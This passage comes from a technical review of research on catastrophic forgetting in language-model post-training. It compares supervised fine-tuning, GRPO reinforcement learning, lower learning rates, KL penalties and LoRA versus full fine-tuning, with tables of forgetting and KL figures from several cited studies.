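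Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out the mathematics of the two-curve case. Let β be the share of the model's probability on old behaviour, and suppose that old and new behaviour don't overlap. If the SFT data contain only new behaviour, the loss includes the term

ln(1/(1 − β)),

which is 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0. Training therefore pushes the old behaviour out completely, even if the model can represent both perfectly. The corresponding term for reverse KL is

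β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

where α is the old behaviour's share of the target. This is lowest at β = α, so the old behaviour survives.

But I think the difference comes more from what the target contains than from the direction of the divergence. The reverse-KL target here already includes the old behaviour, while the SFT data don't. By the paper's formulas, forward KL towards the same mixed target also has its minimum at β = α, and if old examples make up a fraction λ of the SFT data, the old behaviour's share settles at λ. The theory also doesn't model prompts, so it can't predict whether a new way of answering maths questions would spread to other questions.

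### How well does KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a number puzzle. GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT, and removing its KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the original model had written the training answers, but it caused little or none when the model being trained wrote new answers at the start of every epoch.

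These results support the case for on-policy data, but KL was a weaker predictor than in *RL's Razor*. For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues report the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and the KL divergence with the original model first:

| Model and task | SFT on own answers: drop | KL | SFT on a larger model's answers: drop | KL | GRPO: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
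| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. Pooling the tasks understates how well KL predicts forgetting, because the values for Countdown are much larger than those for the other tasks. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, although each is based on only six results.

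Even these correlations come mostly from GRPO, which is low on both measures. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. In these results, KL separates reinforcement learning from SFT but doesn't predict which SFT dataset causes more forgetting.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, also found mixed results when they taught models new facts from documents. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting for news-style documents, but often a negative one for biomedical documents. Each correlation was computed from six results, so even its sign is uncertain.

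#### Larger KL with better retention

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case that seems to contradict the rule that models with a larger KL divergence from the original forget more. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reinforcement learning model had the larger KL divergence but kept more of its other abilities.

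They looked for an explanation in the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They identified 297 heads that the original model used to answer chemistry questions. The reinforcement-learning model still used about 68% of them, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The researchers suggest that preserving such circuits protects old abilities.

This experiment isn't a clean test of *RL's Razor*, because it measured KL on the retention tests instead of the new task and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model instead of the original. The circuit also doesn't easily explain retention, because it was located using chemistry questions, which were the new task. At most, the result is a reason not to treat KL on any set of prompts as a general measure of damage.

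Cheng and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems with reinforcement learning. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The average number of distinct strategies Qwen used per question also fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their theory, a model can keep its original preferences among the strategies that remain after training and still fail on a task that needs a strategy it has lost.

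### Can a lower learning rate do the same job?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the idea that SFT forgets because the answers come from elsewhere. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and added SFT runs with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

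| Model and task | Original SFT: target | Other tasks | Gentler SFT: target | Other tasks | GRPO: target | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 | +21.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 | +21.6 | −0.3 |

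In the first row, gentler SFT matches GRPO on the target with no forgetting. In the second, it retains about as much as GRPO but learns less. GRPO retains more in both 1B comparisons, although SFT learns more in the last one. Most, but not all, of the apparent gap between the methods therefore came from the SFT settings. The comparison may also favour SFT, since Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings with retention in mind and used only one GRPO recipe for each case.

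Their main experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers and is guided at each token by a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. When settings were chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On-policy training may therefore still help when the new task is hard to learn without forgetting.

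The sweep in *RL's Razor* included learning rates and batch sizes close to the ones that worked here, so poor settings don't obviously explain the paper's SFT results. Its model was smaller (3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion), and its demonstrations may also have differed.

Joshi and colleagues argue against the on-policy explanation, but their results could still fit the KL explanation. A lower learning rate may protect old abilities because it keeps the outputs closer to the original model's. They tracked the size of the weight change and the training loss instead of KL, and neither predicted which runs would lead to severe forgetting.

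### Does one KL curve fit every parameterization?

These tests mainly varied the training objective, the data or the learning rate. In *RL's Razor*, every method produced full-rank updates, so its table of predictors has no result for rank. No published study appears to plot forgetting against KL for LoRA, OFT and full fine-tuning together. Padmanabhan and colleagues come closest, because their baselines include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but also learned less of the new material.

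One curve might not fit because updates with the same KL on the trained question can have different side effects. In the earlier example of a maths question and a soup question, training raised the probability of yes on the maths question from 50% to 88%, which is a KL of 0.43 with the original model as the first argument. This KL is the same whether or not the two questions share a weight, but the answer about soup changes only if they do.

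A parameterization could create this kind of difference by changing which prompts' outputs have to change together. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and OFT might produce the same outputs on every maths prompt and still differ on other prompts. The results in *RL's Razor* may fit a curve so closely partly because each comparison used a single way of updating the model.

One robotics result suggests that the parameterization can matter a lot even when the objective is fixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Forgetting was 0.6% with rank-512 LoRA and 40.9% with full fine-tuning. The average effective rank of the updates was similar (303 and 325), but it varied much more across layers under full fine-tuning. This could be an exception to the KL rule, or full fine-tuning could have changed the outputs much more.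 Measuring KL on the training tasks would distinguish these explanations.

The maths models that Li and colleagues trained would also suit this test well, since they cover six parameterizations. It isn't known whether LoRA, which usually caused the least forgetting, also changed the outputs on maths prompts the least.

Experiments that hold the parameterization fixed and add a KL penalty to SFT have had mixed results. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used LoRA on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting and slightly improved learning. Padmanabhan and colleagues, however, found that ordinary fine-tuning damaged instruction following, maths and coding about as much with a KL penalty as without one.

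Changing the training target worked for them. They gave a frozen copy of the model the earlier part of a document, then trained the model to match the copy's predictions for the next sentence without access to that earlier part. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on maths. The new method lowered each score by less than 5 points, and the model learned more from the documents.
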